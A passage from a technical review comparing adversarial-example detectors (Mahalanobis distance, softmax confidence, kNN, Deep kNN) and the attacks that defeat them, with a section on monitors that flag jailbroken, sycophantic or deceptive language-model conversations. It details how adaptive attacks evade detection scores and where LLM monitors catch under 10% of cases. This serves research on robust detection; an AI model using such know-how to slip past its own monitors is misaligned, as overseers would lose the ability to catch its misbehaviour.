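The Mahalanobis distance detects some oblivious attacks far better than confidence does. When Lorenz and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier with PGD, the distance separated attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.95%. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an AUROC of 4.08%, which means it nearly always rated an attacked image as more normal than a clean one. But when they attacked the same classifier with DeepFool, the distance did no better than chance (49.18%) and MSP did somewhat better (60.76%).

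PGD and DeepFool both ignored the detector and fooled the classifier almost every time. PGD pushes the image deep into the wrong class, while DeepFool stops at the boundary.

### The 2018 results

The Mahalanobis distance got its reputation from the results of Lee and colleagues. They tested their full multi-layer detector on two kinds of network and three image collections. The attacks were FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps much as PGD does. They set each layer's weight by training a logistic regression on a tenth of the test images, then evaluated the detector on the rest.

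The Mahalanobis detector had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons with two other detectors when each detector was trained on the attack it faced. One of the two used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a neighbour-based score that later attacks defeated. The second combined MSP with an estimate of how densely the training features surround the input.

They also trained the detectors on FGSM images alone and tested them on the other attacks. The table gives AUROCs (%) for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

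| Attack | Mahalanobis, trained on this attack | Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM | Density and MSP, trained on this attack | Density and MSP, trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 99.57 | 98.91 | 82.28 | 16.16 |
| DeepFool | 91.57 | 78.06 | 81.07 | 76.80 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 95.84 | 93.90 | 55.93 | 56.30 |

When the detector that used confidence was trained on FGSM images and tested on BIM images, its score fell to 16.16% on one network and from 96.80% to 3.10% on the other, a DenseNet. Scores that far below chance mean the detector had learned a real difference but applied it in the wrong direction. Its regression had probably learned from FGSM images that low confidence is suspicious, but BIM produces high confidence. The same change of attack hardly affected the Mahalanobis detector.

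The Mahalanobis detector was less effective against DeepFool. On a ResNet trained on house numbers, the detector trained only on FGSM had an AUROC of 72.20% against DeepFool, compared with 84.30% for the detector that included MSP. This was the only one of 18 tests on unseen attacks in which the Mahalanobis detector did worse. Lee and colleagues also found that distances measured in early layers often detected DeepFool better than distances between the final features, so a detector that uses only the last feature layer loses some of this protection.

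None of these experiments compared a distance with a plain confidence score. Lee and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with MSP on unaltered OOD images, but on adversarial images they compared it only with detectors that used features in some way. Their detector was also trained on adversarial examples, which a defender may not always have.

### Sixteen detectors, four attacks

Lorenz and colleagues compared the two directly by testing 16 post-hoc detectors, which can be added to a classifier without retraining it, on the same attacked images. Besides PGD, FGSM and DeepFool, they used a masked version of PGD that alters only a small patch of the image but can change the pixels there by any amount.

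The tests covered five combinations of network and dataset, but only three sets of results are usable. The published numbers for a 200-class version of ImageNet and for a transformer network called Swin-T are identical, although the networks are quite different. In those columns, each detector also has the same AUROC against FGSM as against DeepFool. This is almost certainly a copying error. The table gives AUROCs (%) for the other three combinations.

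| Network and data | Attack | MSP | Energy | kNN | Relative Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 43.62 | 39.61 | 69.18 | 82.70 | 84.48 |
| | Masked PGD | 74.68 | 73.80 | 75.02 | 75.84 | 69.86 |
| | FGSM | 81.14 | 81.04 | 82.08 | 80.66 | 79.22 |
| | DeepFool | 86.85 | 84.71 | 85.84 | 85.75 | 79.60 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | PGD | 27.04 | 24.49 | 43.07 | 77.08 | 84.18 |
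| | Masked PGD | 66.23 | 66.61 | 64.03 | 74.74 | 50.63 |
| | FGSM | 85.08 | 88.14 | 84.69 | 79.46 | 51.31 |
| | DeepFool | 65.92 | 65.44 | 63.06 | 80.96 | 52.53 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | PGD | 4.08 | 0.12 | 55.74 | 95.23 | 99.95 |
| | Masked PGD | 22.21 | 10.64 | 48.40 | 50.99 | 89.98 |
| | FGSM | 70.45 | 74.42 | 68.43 | 73.33 | 52.93 |
| | DeepFool | 60.76 | 63.79 | 58.09 | 65.11 | 49.18 |

The ordinary Mahalanobis distance beats MSP in only four of the twelve rows, the three with PGD and the one with masked PGD on ImageNet. It loses in the other eight, sometimes badly. On CIFAR-100 under FGSM it is close to chance, while the energy score reaches 88.14%. The relative Mahalanobis distance has a lower best result but beats MSP more often, in nine rows. The kNN score beats MSP in six.

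These AUROCs can also make the detectors look better than they are. On CIFAR-10, when each threshold is set to pass 95% of clean images, the Mahalanobis detector misses 48% of the PGD images and MSP misses 99%. But under DeepFool, the Mahalanobis detector misses 54% and MSP misses 40%. Lorenz and colleagues judge the performance of all 16 detectors inadequate.

They say that only the two Mahalanobis scores had partial success against FGSM, PGD and masked PGD on the ImageNet network. Their own results don't support this for FGSM, where the ordinary Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 52.93% and several output-based scores exceed 70%. They also cite earlier work that says the Mahalanobis distance is resilient because it uses the covariance of the features. That can't be the whole explanation, because the covariance matrix was the same when DeepFool reduced the score to chance.

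Using the features doesn't guarantee resistance to PGD either. Two of the other detectors, ViM and NNGuide, combine features with the network's outputs, and on ImageNet their AUROCs under PGD were 5.16% and 0.12%. Presumably the outputs were misleading enough to outweigh any useful information from the features. The kNN score uses no outputs and still reached only 55.74%, perhaps because it ignores the length of the feature vectors. In Su and colleagues' experiments, length was the main thing that still distinguished PGD images from the wrong class.

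### Why the attack decides the winner

PGD raises the classifier's loss, which for an image of true class $y$ is

$$L = -\log p_y = \log \sum_c e^{a_c} - a_y$$

Once a wrong class $j$ has by far the largest logit, the sum is roughly $e^{a_j}$ and the loss is roughly $a_j - a_y$. This gap can keep growing long after the label has changed, and PGD uses the rest of its budget to widen it. At a loss of 10, the true class has a probability of about 0.005%, and a single wrong class usually has most of the rest.

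MSP performs below chance because clean images vary in confidence, and most PGD images have higher confidence than the typical clean image. The energy score fails in the same way when the attack raises the largest logit above its usual level.

DeepFool stops changing an image at a decision boundary, so the classifier has low confidence in the result. In Lorenz and colleagues' study, MSP detected these images fairly well, at 86.85%, on a CIFAR-10 network that was 95% accurate on clean images. Detection fell to 65.92% on a CIFAR-100 network with 77% accuracy and 60.76% on an ImageNet network with 76% accuracy. Less accurate classifiers are probably unsure about more of their clean images, so low confidence on a DeepFool image stands out less.

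FGSM falls in between. Its single step usually can't raise the loss as far as PGD's many steps do, so the wrong class is less dominant and MSP's AUROC is 70% to 85%. FGSM also fooled the CIFAR-10 network on only 59% of images, so its CIFAR-10 results are a weaker guide to successful attacks.

The two-class plane from the previous section shows why distances have the opposite pattern. The class means are at $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$, and the thresholds are the same as before. An attack moves a normal input from $(-2,0)$ straight towards the other class.

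| Distance moved | End point | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0, 0) | 50%, rejected | 4, accepted | 4, rejected |
| 4 | (2, 0) | 99.97%, accepted | 0, accepted | −0.8, accepted |
| 8 | (6, 0) | nearly 100%, accepted | 16, rejected | 8.8, rejected |

The move of 2 corresponds to DeepFool, and only the Mahalanobis detector accepts the result. A move of 8 carries the input past the wrong class, to a point where the classifier is very confident but which is far from every class, so only the confidence detector accepts it.

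The relative distance is high both for inputs at the boundary and for inputs that have overshot it, so it rejects both. At the boundary, it is high because no single class fits the input much better than the data set as a whole does. This may be why it did so much better than the ordinary distance against DeepFool on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 80.96% compared with 52.53%.

In the middle row, the attack lands exactly on the wrong class's mean and every detector accepts it. An attack that ignores the detector isn't optimized to reach that point, and in a real network it also tends to shift the features in directions that the classifier barely uses. The more of its budget an attack uses after the label has changed, the larger that shift is likely to be. ImageNet images have many times more pixels than CIFAR images, so a similar change per pixel can move their features further, which probably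 helps explain why PGD was easiest to detect on ImageNet.

Lorenz and colleagues found a related difference between the attacks when they used Grad-CAM, which maps the image regions that contribute most to the classifier's answer. Attacked images often had quite different maps from the originals, but for many DeepFool images the map hardly changed. The maps varied a good deal from image to image, so they support the explanation but don't prove it.

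### More perturbation, easier detection

If this account is right, a bigger PGD budget should make confidence worse at detecting attacks and the Mahalanobis distance better. Kalita and Singh (2026) report this pattern in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* They attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with ten steps of PGD at three budgets and measured how well each score separated clean images from attacked ones. The AUROCs (%) are averages over 42 runs.

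| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Energy | 36.6 | 10.6 | 2.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 72.3 | 80.0 | 87.5 |
| Consistency score | 82.9 | 80.0 | 72.6 |
| Embedding drift | 91.4 | 93.6 | 88.8 |

The Mahalanobis distance's advantage over MSP came entirely from the attack. On unaltered photographs of house numbers, the Mahalanobis distance scored 88.9% and MSP 89.0%. On unaltered CIFAR-100 images, MSP led by 85.3% to 80.1%.

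The bottom two rows complicate the case for distances. Kalita and Singh make six slightly altered copies of each image, with changes such as a two-degree rotation, a mild blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the share of copies that keep the original label with how little the top confidence changes. It uses only the classifier's outputs, yet it beat the Mahalanobis distance at the smallest budget and tied with it at 4/255. Embedding drift measures how far the copies' features lie from the image's own features, without reference to known data, and it beat the Mahalanobis distance at every budget.

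To catch PGD, a detector needs to measure something that the attack doesn't push toward normal values, but this doesn't have to be distance from known data. PGD makes the output for one image very confident, but it doesn't make that answer stable when the image is rotated or blurred, or return the features to the middle of a class. MSP fails because it depends on almost the same quantity that the attack raises.

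The consistency score has two drawbacks. It needs seven passes through the network for each image, and on clean images it was slightly worse than MSP at finding the classifier's mistakes, with an AUROC of 90.4% compared with 92.0%.

### Language-model activations

Static tests on language models, in which nobody adapts the inputs to the detector, show a smaller and less consistent gain. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models, which are classifiers that label a conversation safe or unsafe, and tested them on seven kinds of bad behaviour absent from the training data. These included sycophancy, deception about software tools, and jailbreaks, in which a user's prompt gets a model to ignore its safety training.

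They added one of two measures of unfamiliarity to the guard's score. The first, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a new conversation's final-layer activations lie from a single Gaussian fitted to those of safe training conversations. The second, perplexity, is computed from a language model's outputs and measures how badly the model predicts the text. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

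A guard model with nine billion parameters caught 38.8% of the bad conversations on average. Adding perplexity raised this to 43.1%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 44.8%. On jailbreaks, the test set most like an attack, the three figures were 46.3%, 61.1% and 64.7%. The Mahalanobis distance's lead over perplexity was much smaller than the gap between Mahalanobis and MSP under PGD, and perplexity did better on extreme sycophancy. On insecure code and two kinds of deception about tools, the guard with the Mahalanobis distance still caught less than 10%.

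The distance also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that the researchers had translated into Swahili, compared with 10.9% for perplexity. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the reference data cut this to 7.6% without reducing the average share of bad conversations caught. However, this fix only works for unfamiliar kinds of harmless conversation that the developer has thought to include. The 1% false-positive rate applied to familiar conversations and poorly predicted the rate for unfamiliar ones.

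Two other studies also found mixed results. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a simplified Mahalanobis distance to the change in activations from one layer to the next. The clearest anomalies were in dimensions that hardly vary on clean inputs, which fits what Kamoi and Kobayashi found in image networks. The most informative layers differed between model families, so the method monitors every layer. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) trained detectors on the activations of specially fine-tuned models and on several other kinds of feature. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

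Feng and colleagues tested the distance score on unfamiliar conversations, but nobody had designed those conversations to get a normal score, so the results aren't evidence that the method withstands an attacker who tries to get one.

### How much an oblivious test can establish

In an oblivious test, a bad result is much stronger evidence than a good one. If a detector accepts an image that fools the classifier, the size of that image's perturbation is an upper bound on the size an attacker needs. MSP accepted about 99% of PGD images on CIFAR-10, so for nearly all of them a change of 8/255 per pixel was enough, and the attacker didn't have to know that the detector existed. Later experiments can't overturn this result for the networks Lorenz and colleagues tested.

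On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector accepted about 90% of DeepFool images at a threshold that passed 95% of clean ones. DeepFool looks for roughly the smallest change that alters the label, so for the accepted images, evading the detector took almost no more perturbation than changing the label. MSP accepted fewer of the DeepFool images, about 71%.

The good PGD results show only that one procedure, not designed to evade the detector, failed to evade it, so they provide no such bound. The same attacker, still knowing nothing about the detector, would have had a better chance of evading it by stopping PGD earlier or using DeepFool.

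The usual advice to test against strong attacks is therefore misleading for detectors. Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of evaluation, starting with strong attacks on a common dataset and ending with adaptive attacks. At the lowest level they discourage FGSM because its single step makes it less effective than PGD at fooling the classifier. But on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, FGSM was much harder than PGD for the Mahalanobis distance to detect, so dropping it would remove some of the distance's worst results. They recommend evaluating every new OOD detector at the lowest level or beyond, but they don't regard defence against adaptive attacks as the ultimate goal for such detectors. Treating that defence as secondary is reasonable for a detector meant to catch accidental novelties, but not for one meant to stop an attacker.

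Kalita and Singh consider it weak evidence when a detector catches an attack that ignores it, so they tested their own result by changing PGD's objective to also reward answers that stayed stable across the six altered copies. With a moderate weight on stability and a budget of 8/255, the consistency score's AUROC fell from 76% to 67%, while 86% of the attacks still changed the label. A heavier weight lowered the AUROC to 5%, but only 9% of attacks then changed the label, so that figure mostly reflects failed attacks. Under this attack, evading the detector made it harder to change the label. They didn't try stronger versions, and they ran no adaptive attack against the Mahalanobis distance.

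## How are nearest-neighbour detectors attacked?

Some nearest-neighbour detectors measure how far an input's features lie from the closest reference points, while others count those points' labels. Gradient attacks work directly on a distance, but a count of labels has no useful gradient, so label-counting detectors looked robust in early tests. In 2019 researchers began replacing the count with a smooth approximation that has a usable gradient. Attacks using this approximation easily changed the labels given by Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, the best-known of these detectors, but needed a much larger perturbation to get a normal score as well.

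### Votes have no gradient, but distances do

A nearest-neighbour vote finds the $k$ reference points closest to an input and counts their labels. Suppose $k$ is 5 and three of the neighbours are cats. A slight change to the input usually leaves the same five points closest, so the count stays at three and its gradient is zero. If a larger change replaces one of the cats with a dog, the count drops straight to two. The vote is therefore piecewise constant. FGSM and PGD choose their direction from a gradient, so they can't make progress on the vote itself.

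The distance to the $k$-th neighbour has a usable gradient almost everywhere. If $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest reference point to the features $z$, then

$$\nabla_z \lVert z - r_{(k)}\rVert_2 = \frac{z - r_{(k)}}{\lVert z - r_{(k)}\rVert_2}$$

This vector has length 1 and points directly away from the neighbour. An attacker takes a small step towards the neighbour, finds the new $k$-th neighbour and repeats. The gradient may not exist where two points tie for $k$-th place, but the distance is still continuous there because both points are equally far away. Sun and colleagues divide every feature vector by its length, and their score is nearly as easy to attack this way. Its gradient has length $\cos(\theta/2)/\lVert z\rVert_2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the input's features and the neighbour's, so it is zero only when the two point in opposite directions.

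Any resistance that a kNN distance has must therefore come from something other than missing gradients, which would not guarantee robustness anyway. Some nearest-neighbour rules are provably robust, but only when the data are arranged in certain ways. For example, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) proves robustness for the single nearest neighbour when every point has an unambiguous label.

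### The shortest route to a new neighbour

In a simple example, the reference points are a cat at $(0,0)$ and a dog at $(4,0)$, and the input is at $(1,1)$. The cat is 1.41 away and the dog 3.16, so a rule that copies the label of the single nearest neighbour (1-NN) returns "cat". The label changes at the bisector, the vertical line halfway between the two points. The shortest way there is straight to the right, to $(2,1)$, a move of length 1. Moving directly toward the dog reaches the line after 1.05.

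The difference is small here but can be much larger. If the input starts at $(1,5)$, the shortest move still has length 1, while the direct move towards the dog has length 1.94. In an early attack paper, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, took the best move against 1-NN to be a straight line towards some reference point. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, showed that this is wrong and that the straight-line move can be worse by any factor. Their formula for the distance to the bisector gives the right length for the example:

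$$\frac{\lVert x - r_{\text{dog}}\rVert_2^2 - \lVert x - r_{\text{cat}}\rVert_2^2}{2\,\lVert r_{\text{dog}} - r_{\text{cat}}\rVert_2} = \frac{10 - 2}{2 \times 4} = 1$$

A distance threshold changes the attacker's best route. At $(2,1)$ the nearest reference point is 2.24 away, so a detector that rejects anything more than 2 away would reject the altered input. The attacker has to get within 2 of the dog, and the shortest way to do that is now a straight line towards it, with length $3.16 - 2 = 1.16$. In this example, the attacker must move the input 16% further than without the distance test.

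With many reference points, each one has a Voronoi cell, the region of space that is closer to it than to any other reference point. The cells have flat sides, and this makes an exact attack on 1-NN possible. For a reference point $r_j$ with a different label, the attacker solves

$$\min_\delta \lVert \delta\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert x+\delta-r_j\rVert_2^2 \le \lVert x+\delta-r_i\rVert_2^2 \;\text{ for every } r_i \text{ with the original label}$$

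The term $\lVert x+\delta\rVert_2^2$ cancels from both sides of each constraint, so the constraints are linear in $\delta$ and standard software can solve the problem exactly. The attacker solves it once for every reference point with a different label and keeps the smallest $\delta$.

Wang and colleagues proved that the whole procedure takes polynomial time, whereas finding the smallest perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard. On MNIST, each input had about 54,000 candidate reference images, but quick lower bounds ruled out all but two or three on average. The smallest perturbations had an average $L_2$ size of 1.49. Moving straight towards a nearby image with a different label required perturbations of 1.85, which overstates the robustness of 1-NN by 24%.

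An exact attack also lets researchers compare 1-NN with a network without worrying that the attack on 1-NN was too weak. Wang and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 1-NN on the raw pixels misclassified 27% of images and a small convolutional network misclassified 82%. The network's figure came from an ordinary attack, so its true error was at least that high. 1-NN had little advantage on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, where the figures were 78% and 82%. It also misclassified 23% of the unaltered clothing images, compared with 9% for the network.

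### Too many regions to search

For larger $k$, the vote depends on which $k$ points are closest, so each possible set of $k$ reference points has its own region. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) presents an exact attack that searches these regions and also works on decision trees. With $n$ reference points there can be as many as $\binom{n}{k}$ regions, each with up to $k(n-k)$ flat sides. For 2,000 reference points, the maximum is 2,000 regions when $k$ is 1, about 1.3 billion when $k$ is 3, and about 265 trillion when $k$ is 5. Many of them may be empty, but the attacker doesn't know in advance which ones.

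Yang and colleagues therefore also offer an approximate attack, which finds the 50 closest training points with a different label and searches only the regions that contain them. They tested it on a 3-NN rule that distinguished the digits 1 and 7, with each image compressed to 25 numbers. The average perturbation was 0.097 in the $L_\infty$ norm. An older attack, which moved towards the centre of nearby points from the other class, averaged 0.221, so the same rule looked more than twice as robust under that attack.

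Nearest-neighbour methods often seem harder to attack when more neighbours vote, but this may be because the attacks get worse. On a task with two kinds of digit, Wang and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the average perturbation needed to change the classification, and their attack gave an upper bound. The true value lay between 2.27 and 2.49 for $k=1$, and between 2.18 and 3.79 for $k=9$. The upper bound rose by half but the lower bound fell slightly, so the results don't establish that a vote of nine is more robust than a single neighbour.

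Another limitation of exact attacks matters more for detectors. They don't apply when the rule measures distances in a network's feature space. The regions have flat sides in that space, but their borders are curved in pixel space. Because the attacker has to change pixels, the constraints are no longer linear, as the exact method requires.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

These attacks have mainly targeted Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (Deep kNN), which Papernot and McDaniel (2018) proposed to make a trained network's answers more reliable and easier to explain. Deep kNN looks for neighbours at every layer, so it can use disagreement between early and late layers, which may reveal an attack.

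For each layer, the method stores the representations of all the training images. A new input goes through the network, and the method finds the 75 training images closest to it at each layer, measured by the angle between representations. It then counts the neighbours, over all layers, that disagree with a candidate label $c$. The total is the nonconformity:

$$\alpha(x,c) = \sum_{\ell} \#\{\text{neighbours at layer } \ell \text{ whose label is not } c\}$$

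To interpret this number, Papernot and McDaniel use conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with held-out cases whose labels are known. They compute the nonconformity of 750 held-out MNIST images with their correct labels. The p-value of a candidate label is the share of those images that fit their own labels no better than the new input fits $c$:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\#\{\text{held-out images with nonconformity} \ge \alpha(x,c)\}}{\#\{\text{held-out images}\}}$$

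Deep kNN predicts the label with the largest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's credibility. For example, suppose an input has 300 neighbours in total across a network's four layers. If 290 of them are sevens, the label "7" has a nonconformity of 10. If 60 of the 750 held-out images have a nonconformity of 10 or more, the credibility is 8%.

The method becomes a detector when it rejects inputs whose credibility falls below a threshold. Legitimate inputs resemble the held-out images, so a threshold of 0.1 should reject at most about 10% of these inputs.

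Credibility depends on the labels of an input's nearest neighbours, not on their distance. In the two-class plane used earlier, the outlier at $(20,0)$ would have full credibility because its nearest neighbours all belong to the same class, but the Mahalanobis distance would reject it. In practice, foreign inputs often have neighbours with mixed labels, which lowers their credibility. When Papernot and McDaniel showed letters to a system trained on digits, the average credibility was 6%, while the average softmax confidence was 33%.

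The vote itself gave limited protection even against oblivious attacks. The basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, changed each MNIST pixel by up to 0.25 and cut the network's accuracy to 0.7%. Deep kNN classified 16.8% of the same images correctly. It classified 94.4% correctly under Carlini and Wagner's attack, because those images still had many neighbours from the correct class in the early layers. Papernot and McDaniel relied mainly on credibility, which was low for most of the altered images that Deep kNN got wrong.

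Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack on Deep kNN. For each image, they found an image of another class with a similar first-layer representation, then altered the original to match that representation as closely as possible. The attack changed Deep kNN's answer on 19.6% of MNIST images when it could alter each pixel by up to 0.3, and on 70.0% of house-number photographs when it could alter each pixel by up to 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel found the results encouraging and pointed out that the successful images had become ambiguous to people too.

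A 70% success rate is hardly evidence of robustness, and the attack was harder than necessary because it involved copying one particular image at the first layer. An attacker only needs most of the neighbours, over all the layers, to have the wrong label.

### A smooth substitute for the vote

Sitawarin and Wagner built an attack around that weaker requirement. It begins by choosing $m$ guide samples $x_i$, training images that the attacker would like to have as neighbours. In their tests on Deep kNN, these were the 75 images of one wrong class that were closest to the input at the first layer. The attack then looks for a perturbation within the size limit that minimises

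$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{\ell} w_i\, \sigma\!\left( \lVert f_\ell(x_i) - f_\ell(x+\delta)\rVert_2 - \eta_\ell \right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4u}}$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the representation at layer $\ell$, and $\eta_\ell$ is an estimate of how close an image has to be to count as a neighbour. Sitawarin and Wagner set $\eta_\ell$ to the average distance between a training image and its $k$-th neighbour. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for a guide sample of the wrong class and would be −1 for one of the original class.

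The sigmoid $\sigma$ is close to 0 when a guide sample is well inside the threshold and close to 1 when it is well outside. The sum roughly counts the guide samples that are not yet neighbours, but unlike a real count, it has a slope. The sigmoid's slope is 1 at the threshold and 0.07 one unit further out, so the attack works mostly on guide samples that are close to becoming neighbours.

The table compares this attack with Papernot and McDaniel's first-layer attack on MNIST. Credibility is the average over attacks that changed the label, except in the first row, which is for unaltered images.

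| Attack | Size of change | Accuracy left | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.83% | 0.66 |
| First-layer matching | 0.2 per pixel ($L_\infty$) | 88.91% | 0.08 |
| Guide samples | 0.2 per pixel ($L_\infty$) | 17.44% | 0.10 |
| First-layer matching | about 3.4 ($L_2$) | 50.04% | 0.14 |
| Guide samples | about 3.4 ($L_2$) | 0.59% | 0.38 |

With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the guide-sample attack left no correct answers at all.

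Rejecting every image with credibility below 0.1 caught many of these attacks, but it also cut accuracy on clean images from 98.83% to 91.15%, about the drop expected from the calibration. The threshold still let through 28% of the successful attacks at 0.2 per pixel and 43% of those at 0.3. Given the accuracy figures, an attacker could get roughly 23% of all images mislabelled and accepted at 0.2, and 43% at 0.3. The attack was not designed to raise credibility, and Sitawarin and Wagner suggest that simple tuning might raise it further.

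They still considered credibility "a more robust metric for detecting adversarial examples than a softmax score". That is plausible, given how badly softmax confidence did against PGD. But they didn't attack a softmax detector under the same conditions, so their experiment doesn't measure the difference.

In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) found another way to obtain a gradient. They trained a small neural network to predict the mix of labels among an image's neighbours, then ran standard attacks through this substitute. With the basic iterative method, this reduced Deep kNN's accuracy on MNIST to just under 6%, compared with 16.8% when the attack used only the original classifier.

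Li and colleagues' attack also reached higher credibility, averaging 0.46 at an $L_2$ size of 3.0. Sitawarin and Wagner reached 0.38 with a larger change when they limited the $L_2$ size, which is a fairer comparison than the 0.10 in the table that Li and colleagues use. A stricter threshold of 0.5 caught 71% of the attacks in one of Li and colleagues' tests, but it also rejected 48% of clean images.

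### Improving the attack in 2020

In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), Sitawarin and Wagner returned to their own attack and found that it had been far from optimal. The new version minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left\{ w_i \left( \lVert x_i - (x+\delta)\rVert_2^2 - \eta^2 \right) + \Delta,\; 0 \right\} + c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

For Deep kNN, the first term sums the distances between representations over the layers. $\max\{\cdot,0\}$ is the ReLU, which replaces the sigmoid and avoids its numerical problems with large distances. A wrong-class guide sample contributes nothing once it is just inside the threshold, so the attack stops pulling it closer. The tiny constant $\Delta$ prevents ties, and $c$ sets how heavily the attack penalises large perturbations.

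The other changes account for an image's neighbours shifting as the image moves. The 2019 attack chose its guide samples and threshold only once. The new one recomputes both every few steps and adds guide samples from the correct class, moving the image away from them. It also restarts several times from nearby training images of other classes. These are already on the wrong side of the border, so the attack can work back towards the original image instead of getting stuck near it.

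Sitawarin and Wagner tested the attack on a plain nearest-neighbour rule for the digits 3 and 5, with 2,000 reference images. For $k=1$ they could compare the attack's result with the exact answer.

| $k$ | Yang and colleagues | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 (exact) | 3.43 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 2.99 (approximate) | 3.91 | 2.97 |
| 5 | 3.25 (approximate) | 3.98 | 3.09 |

These are average $L_2$ sizes, so smaller numbers mean a better attack. At $k=1$, the 2019 attack's perturbations were 39% larger than the true minimum, and the 2020 attack's were 11% larger. At $k=5$, the 2020 attack took about five minutes, while the approximate method of Yang and colleagues took 44 hours and found larger perturbations. The true minimum at $k=5$ is unknown, so the 2020 attack's error there could be larger than 11%.

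The improvement changed the assessment of several defences. One was a single-layer version of Deep kNN that Sitawarin and Wagner had themselves proposed in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019). Another was a system by Dubey and colleagues that combines features from several layers, compresses them and averages the classifier's outputs for the nearest training images. The 2020 paper tested each defence on an ordinary MNIST network and on one with adversarial training, meaning that its training data included attacked images. The table gives the average $L_2$ change needed to alter the label.

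| Defence | Ordinary network, 2019 attack | Ordinary network, 2020 attack | Adversarially trained, 2019 attack | Adversarially trained, 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kNN | 1.99 | 1.75 | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Single-layer kNN | 2.10 | 1.52 | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues | 2.01 | 1.26 | 2.70 | 2.40 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a perturbation of 1.40 to fool the ordinary network with no nearest-neighbour defence, and 2.83 to fool the adversarially trained one. Judged by the 2019 attack, all three defences made the ordinary network clearly harder to fool. Under the 2020 attack, the gain was about 26% for Deep kNN and 9% for the single-layer version, while the system of Dubey and colleagues was slightly easier to fool than the network alone. Sitawarin and Wagner caution that they tested Dubey and colleagues' system only on MNIST, although it was built for ImageNet.

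None of the defences matched adversarial training used alone. Adding nearest neighbours to the adversarially trained network made it easier to fool, but raised its accuracy on clean images from 96.5% to as much as 98.7%.

Fooling a plain vote among five neighbours in pixel space required a change of 2.19, more than fooling any of the three defences on the ordinary network. The same kind of vote was easier to fool when it used the network's features, which fits the earlier argument that an encoder can turn small pixel changes into large feature changes. However, the plain vote was less accurate on clean images, at 96.7% against 98.8% for Deep kNN.

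Smooth substitutes can also fail without any obvious sign. In their single-layer study, Sitawarin and Wagner put a nearest-neighbour vote on a network that they had adversarially trained against $L_\infty$ changes. The combined model looked very robust to their gradient attack. They then tried the boundary attack, which uses only the model's output labels and no gradients. On the first hundred test images, it found much smaller perturbations, averaging about 2.0 in size. They concluded that the gradients had probably been misleading.

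### What a normal score costs the attacker

The comparisons in the last table concern changing the label. Sitawarin and Wagner also measured how much more perturbation an attack needs to give the wrong label high credibility. They changed the attack to accept a result only if nearly all of its neighbours belonged to the wrong class.

Changing Deep kNN's label took an average $L_2$ perturbation of 1.75. Changing the label and reaching a credibility of at least 0.275 took 3.39, and reaching the maximum of 1 took 4.03. A change of 3.39 spread evenly over an MNIST image would alter every pixel by about 12% of its range. Sitawarin and Wagner noted that changes this large were clearly visible and contained recognisable features of the wrong digit. They concluded that credibility might be a good way to filter out $L_2$ attacks on MNIST, though a better attack could overturn that conclusion.

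This is better evidence for a neighbour-based detector than any of the accuracy figures, because the attacker was trying to defeat the score and needed about twice the perturbation. But a threshold of 0.275 would reject up to about 27% of legitimate images, which few users would accept. At a more usual false-positive rate of 5%, the attacker would need a credibility of only about 0.05. The 2019 attack reached an average credibility of 0.048 at an $L_2$ size of 2.16, although it was not designed to raise credibility, so the extra perturbation needed at that threshold is probably much smaller.

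The figure of 3.39 is also an upper bound, and it may not be tight. Li and colleagues reached an average credibility of 0.46 with changes of about 3.0. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two groups trained separate networks and an average of 0.46 can include many images below 0.275.

### Neighbours that helped the prediction

*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) reports that its detector performed almost as well against an attacker who knew how it worked as against one who did not. The detector uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training image helped or hindered the network's prediction for a given input. The most helpful training images tend to be among a normal image's nearest neighbours in feature space, but far from an attacked image. The detector measures the distances and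 neighbour ranks of the most helpful and most harmful images, then combines them with a logistic regression.

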